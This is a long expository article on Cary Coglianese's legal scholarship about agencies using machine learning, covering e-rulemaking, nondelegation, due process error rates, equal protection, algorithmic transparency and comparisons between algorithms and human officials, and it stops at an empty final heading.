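# Cary Coglianese on Government by Algorithm and the Regulation of AI

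## Background: agencies, algorithms and Coglianese's work before 2017

Cary Coglianese is an American scholar of regulation who holds professorships in law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania. His work on artificial intelligence (AI) addresses two questions: how government may use AI in its own decisions, and how it should regulate the AI that firms build and sell. His best-known article on the first question is *Regulating by Robot* (2017), written with David Lehr, then a research affiliate at Penn. Coglianese and Lehr argued that US agencies can lawfully let algorithms inform their decisions and at times make them. On the second question, he favours management-based regulation, under which a firm must analyse its own risks, plan against them and monitor the results. Penn Today's *Guardrails versus leashes* presents this approach to general readers as a more flexible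 way to keep AI safe. The two questions overlap in a 2023 article on regulating machine learning, in which Coglianese advised regulators to develop their own data science skills and to consider using machine learning themselves.

Coglianese trained in law and political science at the University of Michigan, where he earned his doctorate (Penn Carey Law, 2024). His 1994 dissertation concerned litigation and bargaining over agency rules. He then taught at Harvard's Kennedy School until 2006, according to a witness biography from the U.S. Congress (2023), and founded its Regulatory Policy Program. At Penn he founded and still directs the Penn Program on Regulation, a research centre. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's profile, *Cary Coglianese*, adds that he created The Regulatory Review, a daily online publication on regulatory law, and held roles at the Administrative Conference of the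 United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, including chair of its Rulemaking Committee. Penn's Optimizing Government Project brought scholars together to discuss government use of machine learning, and The Regulatory Review published a series of essays on that theme, *Optimizing Government* (2017).

### What agencies do

Congress writes statutes in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Agencies grant licences, issue payments, decide claims and set rules (Coglianese, 2021, *Administrative Law in the Automated State*). American law divides most of this activity into two kinds.

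Adjudication is an agency's decision about a particular person or firm, such as the Social Security Administration's decision on whether an applicant's illness qualifies her for disability benefits. That agency handles as many as 2.5 million such claims a year. In rulemaking, an agency issues general rules that bind everyone they cover, such as the requirement that carmakers install air bags. Rules far outnumber statutes. In the year to September 2002, the federal government published 4,153 new rules, while Congress enacted 245 laws.

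Until about the middle of the twentieth century, agencies often made policy through adjudication. They decided a case against one firm, and others in the industry treated the decision as precedent. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gave agencies a simpler route. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, invites anyone to send written comments, and then publishes the rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Since 1981 presidents have also required an economic analysis of every major rule, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews, and the explanation accompanying an important rule can run past 100 pages. Some scholars complain that rulemaking has "ossified".

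People affected by a rule or decision can usually challenge it in court, a process called judicial review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge checks whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave coherent reasons, and strikes down action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge does not make the decision again. A rule that fails review normally goes back to the agency, which must justify it better or change it. Agencies therefore need explanations that a court can follow, and machine learning makes those harder to give.

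### Regression and machine learning

Suppose a tax agency wants to predict which businesses will fail to pay. With the older method, regression, an analyst first picks the factors that seem relevant and writes down how they combine, for example:

unpaid tax = b₀ + b₁ × (years in business) + b₂ × (last year's debt)

The computer then finds the values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ that bring the equation closest to past records. The result is easy to interpret. For example, a negative b₁ means that older businesses tend to owe less, all else being equal. According to Coglianese and Lehr, the equation expresses what the analyst already believed about the relationships, and the regression estimates their size and direction.

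In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to predict, without a person specifying how each factor counts. The analyst supplies the data and an objective function, the mathematical statement of what the algorithm is set to maximise or minimise. Coglianese and Lehr give the example of sorting mail by handwritten postcode. The data are images of digits, each labelled with the right answer, and the objective is to classify as many as possible correctly. The program goes through the images repeatedly, tries many mathematical descriptions of shapes, and keeps those that lower the error rate. It may come to use a downward-facing semicircle at the top as a sign of a 2, although nobody programmed it to look for one.

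Machine learning improves accuracy, especially where nobody knows enough to write a good equation in advance, but the user can no longer say which features produced a given answer. One common method, the random forest, builds thousands of decision trees and averages their predictions. An analyst who inspects a single tree learns nothing about how the whole forest reaches its result. The patterns an algorithm finds also do not establish causes. An algorithm may forecast fewer crimes by older people, but that does not show that age itself reduces crime.

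Ordinary regression, like machine learning, has an objective function, which is the sum of the squared errors it minimises. The methods differ mainly in how much of the equation's form a person fixes beforehand. In both, people choose the goal. Someone at the tax agency has to decide whether missing a defaulter is worse than pursuing a business that would have paid, and by how much. In 2021 Coglianese wrote that new techniques for explaining algorithms' outputs would probably make the label "black box" less apt.

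### Electronic rulemaking

Coglianese studied the use of the Internet in rulemaking before he turned to algorithms. Into the 1990s, people commented on rules by sending paper, sometimes in triplicate, and went to a room of filing cabinets in Washington to read the record. The Department of Transportation put its complete records online in 1998. In January 2003, the Bush administration opened Regulations.gov, where anyone could find a proposed rule and comment on it. The law professor Stephen Johnson had already predicted that the Internet would "change everything" about public participation.

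In *E-Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2004) synthesized the discussions at two workshops that his Harvard program held in 2002 and 2003 with specialists and with regulators from more than ten agencies. He warned that the views in the article were not necessarily his own. Participants saw websites as only a start. They wanted software that would search studies, sort comments by issue, pull out the relevant passages and flag conflicts between rules. Some of this was feasible, since the best text-sorting systems at the time could place documents in dozens of categories with about 85% accuracy.

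The workshops settled on four goals for the technology: more democratic legitimacy, better policy decisions, lower administrative costs and higher compliance. *The Internet Still Might (but Probably Won't) Change Everything*, a later paper on the same field, describes these goals as widely accepted. Participants also agreed that the success of each new tool should be judged against the results agencies could obtain without it. Coglianese later applied much the same test to AI, comparing algorithms with the officials they would replace.

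Coglianese was more sceptical about public participation than many of the people he had brought together. In the 25 EPA rulemakings he had studied for his doctorate, individual citizens had filed only about 6% of the comments. Many workshop participants expected a dramatic rise in the number of comments, but Coglianese (2004), in *The Internet and Citizen Participation in Rulemaking*, replied that the technology "merits no special optimism". He also doubted that a large increase in comments would be welcome, because regulators might start trying to satisfy commenters when their duty is to choose the option that best carries out the statute.

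In *Citizen Participation in Rulemaking* (2006), Coglianese tested the prediction by comparing participation before and after agencies went online. He found little difference: ordinary citizens still seldom commented. Commenting had become easier, but most people still lacked the technical knowledge needed to understand a proposed rule, which was the main obstacle. In *Weak Democracy, Strong Information*, Coglianese therefore proposed a more modest aim. Information technology could bring in more of the informed and affected parties, and so give officials better information, even if it never produced mass participation. Little had changed by 2011, when Nextgov's *E-rulemaking gets a fresh push* reported that Coglianese and others saw online rulemaking lagging behind other parts of open government.

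By 2006 Coglianese had spent several years checking large claims about what a new technology could do for government, and had found that the claims about democracy did not hold up. He still hoped that computers could help officials know more.

One idea from the workshops went beyond participation to the form of the rules themselves. Participants called it "TurboTax" rules, after the American software that asks taxpayers questions and works out their returns. An agency normally publishes a rule as text, and firms pay lawyers or buy software to find out what it requires. Under this proposal, the agency would issue the software as the rule. Researchers at Stanford had shown how this might work for wheelchair access. Written standards typically fix measurements, such as the width of a doorway. The Stanford program simulated someone using a wheelchair in the building, so an unusual layout could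 pass if the person could get through it.

Thirteen years later, Coglianese and Lehr cited this passage in a footnote on what a rule would look like if an algorithm produced it. They assumed the rule would take the conventional form, with the algorithm's output as a fixed requirement, such as an emissions limit. If rerunning the algorithm on new data produced a different limit, the agency would have to begin a new rulemaking unless it had good cause to skip the procedure. They also considered a single rule announcing that an algorithm would set the requirement from then on and update it continuously. They thought such a rule might face problems because agencies must give reasons for their rules and make them transparent. It would also go much further than what the workshops had discussed. In the wheelchair program, people had chosen the standard of access and the software applied it, whereas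 under a continuously updating rule the software would set the standard as well.

### The optimizing economy

A decade after the participation studies, Coglianese turned to what companies were doing with algorithms. *Optimizing Government for an Optimizing Economy* (Coglianese, 2016), a chapter for the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, starts with businesses such as Uber, Airbnb, online finance firms and makers of "precision" medicine. He says these businesses grow by tailoring products to individual customers and by matching existing resources, such as spare rooms, with people who want them. *Smarter Regulation for the "Optimizing Economy"*, a summary in The Regulatory Review, which he founded, lists customisation, machine learning and better use of scattered resources as the three features he saw in this economy.

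A regulator, by contrast, writes one rule for everybody, partly for the sake of equal treatment. Coglianese called the result an "optimization mismatch" between the public and private sectors. For example, an inspector can test a sample from a batch of identical pills against a single specification, but if a medicine is tailored to each patient's genes, the specification varies too, and checking quality takes far more precise monitoring. Regulators may also not know what risks these new products pose, if any.

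He proposed that government build the same kind of capacity. It should recruit and keep staff who understand data analysis, modernise its computers, link databases across agencies and apply machine learning to them, and learn from how earlier governments had handled new technologies. He warned officials against both ignoring the risks of the new businesses and stifling those businesses.

Coglianese's argument contains two claims that need separate support. The first, that regulators who oversee a lender's algorithm need people able to examine it, is sound. The second, that regulators should use algorithms to decide their own cases, also requires that machine learning make their work better or faster. The argument for machine learning is strong in some markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission was setting up systems to process a billion trading records a day, many with time stamps to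 the microsecond, which is more than any human staff could read. The argument is weaker for a business like Airbnb, where the hard part is often deciding what the law should require of someone who lets out a spare room, and faster computation does not help much with that. The generality of rules is also partly a strength, because an agency that tailored its demands to each firm would have to show that it still treated like firms alike.

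Coglianese (2018) reissued the essay in a Penn law journal as *Optimizing Regulation for an Optimizing Economy*. The abstract was almost identical, but "optimizing government" became an "optimizing system of regulatory oversight" and the call for a more skilled government workforce became a call for more skilled regulators. *Antitrust by Algorithm* (2022) applies a similar argument to enforcing competition law.

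The 2016 essay's most important use came sooner, in *Regulating by Robot*, where Coglianese and Lehr cited it to support the claim that a faster and more complex economy "surely demands that government agencies keep pace" by using the same analytic tools. The law might not allow this, since administrative law assumes that human beings make the government's decisions. They knew of no earlier scholarship that had comprehensively worked through the constitutional and administrative questions.

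## 2017: the case that agencies may lawfully decide by algorithm

Coglianese and Lehr thought that most government uses of machine learning raised no serious legal problem, and they began by identifying the uses that might. Three properties of machine learning concerned them: it is self-learning, it is a "black box", and it is fast and automatic, so an output can take effect before any official has considered it.

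Their main example is pipeline safety. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration had explored using regression to decide where to send its inspectors. Coglianese and Lehr imagined a learning algorithm that analyzes hundreds of variables, from operators' tax returns to the diversity of their workforces, along with live readings from remote sensors. When the forecast risk for a section of pipeline gets too high, the system sends a shutdown order directly to the operator's computer and the valves close. No one chooses which variables matter or has time to object, and no one can readily explain why the system shut down that section rather than the next one.

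If the same forecast only sent an inspector to the site, there would be little to litigate, because courts leave inspection priorities to the agency. Some agencies already pick sites at random, and an agency that may do that may presumably use a better method. The legal question therefore depends on whether courts review that kind of action at all, and on whether the algorithm's role is supportive (it informs an official's own judgment) or determinative (its output settles the decision).

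| | Left to the agency's discretion | Adjudication | Rulemaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Ranking restaurants for inspection | Helping to check the quality of disability decisions | Predicting which chemicals are toxic, to guide further testing |
| Determinative | Dispatching inspectors automatically | Shutting down a pipeline (legal question) | Choosing a workplace-safety rule (legal question) |

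The grid is a rough guide, because a statute could forbid even a supportive use and an agency could target its inspections in a discriminatory way. The line between the rows is also hard to enforce, as the judge and scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had warned. If an official approves every recommendation without reading it, the algorithm is nominally supportive but in practice makes the decisions.

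### A rule chosen by simulation

Rulemaking is harder to automate than adjudication. An agency may need only a forecast to decide whether to close a pipeline, but the case for a new rule depends on the effects the rule will cause, and machine learning does not identify causes. Coglianese and Lehr proposed putting the learning algorithm inside an agent-based model, a simulation in which artificial actors observe their surroundings and act towards a goal.

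Their example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace-safety rules. Officials first write a list of possible rules, including no rule at all. Under each option, simulated employers try out responses, such as complying or not, and learn which one earns the most profit. A simulated OSHA then compares the outcomes and picks the option that scores best on the real agency's objective function. In symbols, if R is the list of options and W the objective function:

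a(r) = the employers' most profitable response to rule r

chosen rule = the r in R with the highest W(r, a(r))

People have to supply both R and W. They also have to supply much of the simulation, because past data come from a world without the proposed rule. The agency must generate artificial data, which requires knowing in advance how the parts of the system affect one another. Researchers had built such a simulation for the movement of infectious patients around a hospital, but Coglianese and Lehr doubted that regulators would often know as much about complex financial instruments or industrial plants. They expected people to keep making the most consequential rules. Their real-world example of "rulemaking by robot" was modest. In Los Angeles, a system uses data from street sensors to control when each traffic light turns red, and therefore when drivers must stop.

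### Nondelegation

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency make rules only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts have accepted even an instruction to act in the "public interest" as such a principle. Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that if a goal that vague is enough, one precise enough for a computer must be too. An algorithm cannot run without an objective function, so if Congress authorised the use of an algorithm, it would presumably say what the algorithm should maximise.

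This argument is incomplete, because the intelligible principle has to come from Congress. In Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001), the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot save an over-broad statute by adopting limits of its own. If OSHA's staff write W, they show that the agency has a clear goal but add nothing to the statute. Coglianese and Lehr's argument works best where Congress itself has the algorithm in mind, but they conceded that an agency head is more likely to adopt one under an older statute. The intelligible principle is then whatever that statute already contained, which will usually be enough.

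Who receives the delegated power is a harder problem. In 1936 the Supreme Court called delegation to private parties "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", and delegation to a machine might seem even worse. Coglianese and Lehr answered that private firms have interests of their own, whereas an algorithm optimises what officials tell it to, and officials can reject its output or switch it off. They saw the algorithm as a measuring instrument, and argued that the Food and Drug Administration does not delegate its power to a thermometer when it uses one to decide how cold to keep fish.

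They had a precedent in Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC (2004). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited how many radio stations one owner could hold in a local market and relied on a private company, Arbitron, to measure those markets. The appeals court found no improper delegation because the commission still judged what served the public interest.

The comparison with Arbitron fits the OSHA simulation less well than it fits the pipeline. Arbitron measured a quantity used in a rule the FCC had written, while the simulation's output is the rule. Coglianese and Lehr replied that once officials have fixed the options and the goal, finding the maximum is only measurement. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the data and the tuning also affect which option wins. Coglianese and Lehr themselves warned that junior analysts might make choices about data and tuning without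 seeing the consequences. They also assumed that an algorithm could not write regulatory content from scratch, which language models can now do.

### Due process and error rates

The government must give people notice and a fair chance to be heard when it deprives them of liberty or property, including benefits such as disability payments. Courts use Mathews balancing, the test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), to decide how much procedure is enough. They weigh the private interest, the risk of error (and how far extra safeguards would reduce it) and the government's interest, including cost. In Mathews, the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration stop disability payments after a review on paper, with no prior hearing. Six years earlier, in Goldberg v. Kelly, it had required an in-person hearing before officials ended welfare payments. Coglianese and Lehr accepted that Goldberg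 might still rule out algorithms for those decisions.

An algorithm does not change the private interest, and it may save the government a good deal of money, so the argument depends on error. Machine learning has an advantage here because analysts can estimate its error rate before use by running it on test data. Coglianese and Lehr then looked for the error rates that judges had found tolerable.

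| Error rate | Case | Description | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) | Low enough that a hearing would add less than in Goldberg | Supreme Court |
| 4.4% | General Electric v. Jackson (2009) | "Acceptable" | District court |
| 11.67% | Atkins v. Parker (1985) | "High risk" | Dissenting justice |
| 18.96% | Graves v. Meystrik (1977) | "Slight" risk | District court |
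| 30% | Markadonatos v. Woodridge (2014) | "Very high" | Dissenting judge |
| 50% | Humphries v. Los Angeles (2008) | "Substantial risk" | Appeals court, later reversed on other grounds |

Coglianese and Lehr saw disagreement in the middle of this range. Most of that disagreement comes from including the two dissents, which are not binding. Coglianese and Lehr concluded that a rate below 5% should be safe.

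Courts, however, have mostly counted reversals on appeal, which miss everyone who suffers a mistake and does not appeal. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agency ends benefits for 100,000 people and 8% of those decisions, or 8,000, are wrong. If 40% of the people wrongly cut off appeal and win, there are 3,200 reversals, a rate of 3.2%, just under the figure in Mathews. Now suppose an algorithm makes the same 100,000 decisions and gets 6% of them wrong. Its error rate looks almost twice as bad as the agency's 3.2% reversal rate, yet 2,000 fewer people suffer a mistake. If the same share appealed and won, the algorithm's reversal rate would be 2.4%.

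To get comparable figures, Coglianese and Lehr suggested a delay between the algorithm's decision and the loss of benefits, so that people could ask for a hearing and the agency could count reversals. This would help, but an agency seldom knows its true error rate (the 8%), and if its test data consist of past human decisions, they contain the mistakes those humans made. Reversals can also fall because people who cannot find out why the algorithm ruled against them are less likely to win their appeals, even when the decision was wrong.

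Coglianese and Lehr recognised this problem in the pipeline case. The operator may have no physical evidence that the section would have held, so it has to challenge the algorithm itself, which few lawyers or hearing officers can do. They proposed a body of independent statistical experts or, more probably, a public rulemaking with expert review before the system goes into use. Their due process argument depends on some such review, because a low average error rate does not give anyone a chance to contest her own case.

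### Race as a variable

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection bars the federal government from discriminating on purpose, but unequal results alone do not violate it. If an agency classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a close fit between that interest and the classification. For most other actions, the government needs only a rational reason.

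An agency might want to include race as a variable to improve accuracy. If one group is much smaller than another and its circumstances differ, a race-blind algorithm will mostly fit the larger group and make more mistakes about the smaller one. Coglianese and Lehr argued that including race need not trigger strict scrutiny. In the earlier cases, race had affected everyone in a group the same way. The University of Michigan, for example, gave 20 points to every undergraduate applicant from an underrepresented minority. In a learning algorithm, the effect of race depends on all the other variables, so it may help one member of a group and hurt another. They saw no suspect classification without what they called "categorically different treatment".

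The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst had argued the opposite in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They reasoned that the goal of such an algorithm is to classify, so including a variable like race creates a suspect classification. Coglianese and Lehr replied that this confuses two senses of "classification". An algorithm can classify taxpayers as likely or unlikely cheats without classifying them by race, and the legal question, they argued, is whether belonging to a group brings a consistent advantage or disadvantage.

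That answers the point about wording but leaves a gap, because equal protection is a right of individuals. If two taxpayers are identical except for race and the algorithm picks only one for an audit, she was audited because of her race, and it hardly helps her that race favoured someone else in her group.

Their argument about intent also has a weakness. A hostile official could run the algorithm with and without race and keep the version with the more unequal results. Coglianese and Lehr responded that the official could not foresee the disparity, because results on test data might not hold for the real population. Yet their due process argument depends on test results holding for that population. An agency that cites its test data to prove accuracy can hardly argue that the same data gave no warning of a racial disparity.

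### Reasons, disclosure and trade secrets

An agency must explain its rules well enough to survive "arbitrary or capricious" review. Coglianese and Lehr thought it could do so by disclosing the algorithm's objective function, optimisation method and input variables. In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, a short summary for an Oxford law blog, they added that officials need not prove that regulating X causes a fall in Y, provided the rule optimises a well-constructed objective. They expected judges to be lenient because the Supreme Court had said in 1983 that courts should be at their "most deferential" towards scientific predictions at the frontier of an agency's expertise.

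In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) distinguished two duties. "Fishbowl transparency" lets the public see what government is doing, through open meetings and access to documents. "Reasoned transparency" requires officials to explain why they acted, and machine learning makes this duty harder to meet than the first. If the Federal Aviation Administration licensed pilots by using an algorithm to forecast their risk from training flights and other records, it might well choose safer pilots, but it could not tell a rejected applicant in ordinary words why she had failed. Coglianese and Lehr replied that transparency law is pragmatic, and that an agency complies by showing that the algorithm's goal is lawful, that the system works correctly towards that goal and that officials use it as intended.

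All of this justifies the system rather than the individual decision, and courts have differed on whether that is enough. *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (Coglianese and Lampmann 2021) compares two cases. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, although the vendor had disclosed the variables but not their weights. In Houston, teachers sued a school district that had used a private firm's algorithm to judge their performance and decide whom to dismiss. A federal court let their due process claim go to a jury because they could not challenge their scores without the firm's information. The district could not defend itself because the firm claimed the details as a trade secret.

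In an interview with Federal News Network, Coglianese called vendors' secrecy a "second layer of opacity" on top of the mathematics. He and Lampmann proposed to remove it through procurement contracts that require vendors to disclose the algorithm's goal, the validation methods and results, and each affected person's own data. A vendor could keep its source code secret but would agree to let a judge inspect protected material privately if someone sued. They argued that the goal cannot be a trade secret, because the government set it, and that validation information shows how well a system performs without revealing how the firm built it. Such terms look achievable because agencies do not always give in to vendors' demands for secrecy, as Brauneis and Goodman found in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* from government contracts they obtained through public-records requests.

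The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2021), in *Transparency's AI Problem*, doubts that transparency law can be relied on this much. She argues that algorithms amplify existing weaknesses in the Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents, including privatisation, secrecy and disclosure only on request. In *Access to Algorithms* she reports that governments often refuse requests by calling the information proprietary. Her criticism applies directly to the 2017 article, in which Coglianese and Lehr cited the Act's exemptions for trade secrets and law enforcement among the reasons an agency could lawfully withhold parts of an algorithm. They urged agencies to disclose more than the minimum, but secrecy may be lawful only because the law requires little disclosure.

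Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, likewise found that conventional administrative-law review falls short, both before and after an agency adopts such a tool. One of their cases is the Securities and Exchange Commission's use of AI to choose enforcement targets, which belongs in the column of Coglianese and Lehr's grid for decisions that courts seldom review.

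The best reply to Bloch-Wehba is that an agency can require disclosure in its contract with the vendor. The vendor then has a duty to disclose before anyone files a request, and the agency has its own reason to insist on that duty, as the Houston schools discovered. Such a contract works well against a secretive vendor but does much less about a secretive agency, because the people affected are not parties to it and will usually struggle to enforce it.

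### Later Supreme Court rulings

The nondelegation argument has held up best. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the charges that pay for subsidised telephone and internet service. The majority kept the intelligible-principle test and accepted a private company's role in calculating the fund's needs, because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decision. The Court thus endorsed reasoning close to the Arbitron argument. Under the FCC's rules, the charge takes effect if the commission does nothing for fourteen days, which suggests that an official need not actively approve every output. But fourteen days gives officials time to review the charge, so the ruling offers less support for a trading rule that adjusts itself by the second.

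The equal protection argument has fared worst. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Court struck down an admissions system that weighed race among many other factors and assigned it no fixed points. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that race may never operate as a "negative" or a stereotype. Coglianese and Lehr's distinction still holds in a narrow sense, since Harvard's preference consistently favoured certain groups. But if a taxpayer's race tips the algorithm against her, race has operated as a negative by any ordinary reading, and an agency would be rash to rely on the 2017 argument now. The Court also faulted the universities' goals as too vague to measure. An objective function would answer that criticism but would not satisfy the rest of strict scrutiny. An agency can still leave race out of its algorithm, and unequal results alone would not make the algorithm unconstitutional,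 but the agency would lose the gain in accuracy for smaller groups.

Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) had a more mixed effect. It ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Coglianese and Lehr had relied on that deference for statutes that assign a decision to "the Secretary". They doubted that a court would find it unreasonable for an agency to read such a statute as letting the Secretary use an algorithm, though they warned that the standard might change. A judge must now find the best reading independently. The comparison with thermometers could still persuade that judge, but he or she may conclude that Congress meant a human to decide. Courts still review agencies' factual findings and policy choices deferentially after Loper Bright, so the argument that they will respect complex models largely survives.

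Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, interprets the Court's limits on agency power since *Loper Bright* as an effort to shrink administration back to a comprehensible size. If he is right, judges may be reluctant to accept an algorithm that nobody can explain, even where the doctrine allows it. An agency would be safest with a new statute that authorises the algorithm and states its goal. Coglianese and Lehr's nondelegation argument is also strongest under such a statute.

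## 2018 to 2022: comparing algorithms with human officials

Having argued that agencies may lawfully use machine learning, Coglianese turned to whether they should. In his view, an official considering an algorithm should ask whether it would do a particular job better than the people and procedures that do it now. The human baseline is how well those people and procedures actually perform. An algorithm that brings no improvement fails this test, but a biased or opaque one can pass if the officials it replaces are worse.

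### Human judgment as an algorithm

*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), by Coglianese and Alicia Lai, then a clerk at a federal appeals court, gave the fullest version of the argument. They describe human judgment as an algorithm too, because the brain turns information into decisions through its own neural networks, and legislatures, courts and agencies follow procedures that combine many people's judgments into one. People forget, tire and hold racial prejudices, and in groups they suppress dissent or leave the work to others. Coglianese and Lai argue that government already has the faults critics find in digital algorithms: complexity, inscrutability and a tendency toward bias. In a shorter essay, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they concluded that officials need only compare a digital system with the imperfect process it would replace, not guarantee that it is perfect.

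Calling a judge's reasoning an algorithm uses the word loosely, because an engineer can run a program twice on the same file, or change one fact and see what happens, and nobody can do that with a judge. The argument works without the metaphor, but it does require evidence that officials make enough mistakes to be worth reducing.

Coglianese cited a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one Social Security hearing office, whose rates of granting disability claims ran from under 10% to over 90%. Three judges granted no more than 30% of their claims, and three others granted more than 70%. Unless the judges were seeing very different claimants, the result depended heavily on who heard the case. The spread is strong evidence of inconsistency, but it doesn't show which judges were right. An algorithm trained on their past decisions would be more consistent but not necessarily more correct.

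The evidence on bail is better, because it includes what defendants did after release. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, cite a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on New York City arrests to predict which defendants would misbehave before trial. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so Kleinberg's team used the differences between judges. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm pick more of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results. They estimated that the algorithm could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. That figure comes from a simulation that assumes judges would follow the algorithm. Later work is consistent with this finding. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports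 an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct.

Coglianese and Lai's most dramatic examples are much less useful. They list the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Challenger explosion and the slow American response to COVID-19, though they add that AI would not necessarily have prevented any of them. Each was close to unique, so an algorithm would have had few similar cases to learn from. Under Coglianese's earlier framework for choosing what to automate, these decisions should stay with people.

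### A framework for choosing

In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for ACUS, Coglianese considered three ways to weigh an algorithm against the existing process. The first was Mathews balancing, which he thought too narrow because, for algorithms, nearly everything in it depends on accuracy. The second was a full benefit-cost analysis, which would count every effect but require a common unit for all of them. He doubted that an agency could meaningfully weigh staff time saved against extra errors that fall mostly on a racial minority. He chose the third, a checklist on which officials rate the human process and the algorithm on each criterion, for example with a plus, a minus or something in between, and then look at the whole table. This avoids false precision but leaves officials a lot of freedom to decide which criteria matter.

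Before comparing an algorithm with human officials, an agency needs staff, computing power and a goal that someone can write as an objective function. Deciding benefit claims accurately may be such a goal. If the agency also wants the decisions to be fair, someone has to define fairness and say how much accuracy to give up for it before a programmer can write the function. Human officials can decide claims without making that trade-off explicit.

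Even a precise goal can be the wrong one. For years federal regulators judged medicine packaging by how well it kept children out. Many adults found the packages so hard to open that they didn't close them again, and the regulators had to redefine the goal.

The agency also needs data on many similar cases, and the data must resemble the cases the algorithm will handle. An economic forecasting model trained on ordinary years may fail in a pandemic. Coglianese pointed out that human judgment may fail then too, so the algorithm should again be judged against human performance.

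Coglianese's example of a task with enough data was reading x-rays to decide whether a miner qualifies for black lung benefits. He contrasted it with asylum claims, where an applicant must show a "well-founded fear" of persecution and the relevant circumstances may be unique. The table applies the rest of his framework to the x-ray example.

| Step | Applied to x-rays in black lung claims |
|---|---|
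| Clear goal | Mostly met: detect the disease correctly. The agency must still decide how many sick miners it will miss to avoid paying healthy ones. |
| Adequate data | Probably met, since the images are numerous and alike. If the labels are doctors' readings, they include doctors' mistakes. |
| External validity | Needs checking whenever scanners or mining conditions change. |
| Better outcomes | Compare accuracy, cost and delay with the present readers, and check whether errors fall mainly on one group of miners. |
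| Legal and public risk | High stakes for the miner. The risk is lower if the reading is one input, and higher if it settles the claim. |

Reading an x-ray resolves only part of a claim, because a miner must also show that the disease is disabling. So the framework supports automating only that step, at least at first. Coglianese suggested running an algorithm alongside officials for a time. In the Daedalus essay he added that expert panels could examine the cases where the two disagree. That would help here, because the doctor might be the one who is wrong. He also wanted agencies to evaluate a new system early, before they lose the staff who know how to do the work without it.

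Coglianese distinguished three roles for an algorithm's output when assessing legal risk. It can inform an official's decision, serve as a default that an official can override, or be the final decision. A lawsuit is more likely when the algorithm has a larger role and when the stakes are higher. But high stakes can also be a reason to automate, because mistakes do more harm and a real gain in accuracy is worth more.

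*Assessing Automated Administration* keeps most of this and puts more weight on justification. Coglianese and Lai advise agencies to publish their validation data, involve the public in designing high-stakes systems and consider outside audits. They also warn against contractors' sales pitches, since the agency will take the blame if the system fails. They go too far in one claim, that human limitations "almost singlehandedly make the case for governmental use of AI tools". Human error is a good reason to look for alternatives, but an agency must still test whether a given tool is better, as their own framework requires.

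In December 2020 ACUS adopted *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which identifies issues for agencies to consider when they adopt or modify AI systems, including concerns about displacing human discretion. Coglianese said in a March 2021 talk that his report had contributed to the statement (Harvard Kennedy School 2021). The statement did not require agencies to show that an algorithm performs better than human officials before using it.

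### What courts and agencies were using

In *AI in Adjudication and Administration* (2021), Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor surveyed how American courts and agencies were using algorithms. They found no court using machine learning to decide cases. Judges did consider risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, but these scores came from formulas that did not use machine learning. Agencies had gone further, using machine learning to help deliver services, run internal operations and target enforcement. Even there, Coglianese and Ben Dor found no fully automated decision-making of the kind imagined in *Regulating by Robot*.

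David Engstrom, Ho, Sharkey and Cuéllar (2020), in *Government by Algorithm*, surveyed 142 federal agencies and found that 64 of them, or 45%, had planned, tried or adopted some form of AI. The agencies had built just over half of the applications in-house, so vendors' secrecy is a smaller part of the problem than much of the legal literature suggests. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, describes tools used at the Social Security Administration, where a judge still decides the claim. One tool predicts which claims will probably succeed so that staff can move them up the queue. Another checks draft decisions for errors, such as citations of regulations that do not exist.

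These are supportive uses, so agencies had little direct experience for comparing officials with algorithms in the determinative role. The best figures for that comparison came from simulations like the one on bail.

Coglianese also applied the comparison to particular fields. In *Antitrust by Algorithm*, he and Lai predicted that competition authorities would need machine learning because digital markets give firms subtler ways to evade the law. In *Deploying Machine Learning for a Sustainable Future* (2020), Coglianese made a similar case for environmental agencies, which face more problems with less money. A study of water pollution inspections by Miyuki Hino and colleagues (2018) gives this some support. They used past inspections to predict which facilities would fail, and estimated that, in the most favourable case, sending inspectors to the riskiest ones could find about 600% more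 violators. When they kept some chance of inspection for every facility and stayed within each state's budget, the estimated number of violations found roughly doubled. That would still be a large gain, and a firm wrongly flagged as risky would face an inspection, not the loss of its licence.

### Expertise, accountability and empathy

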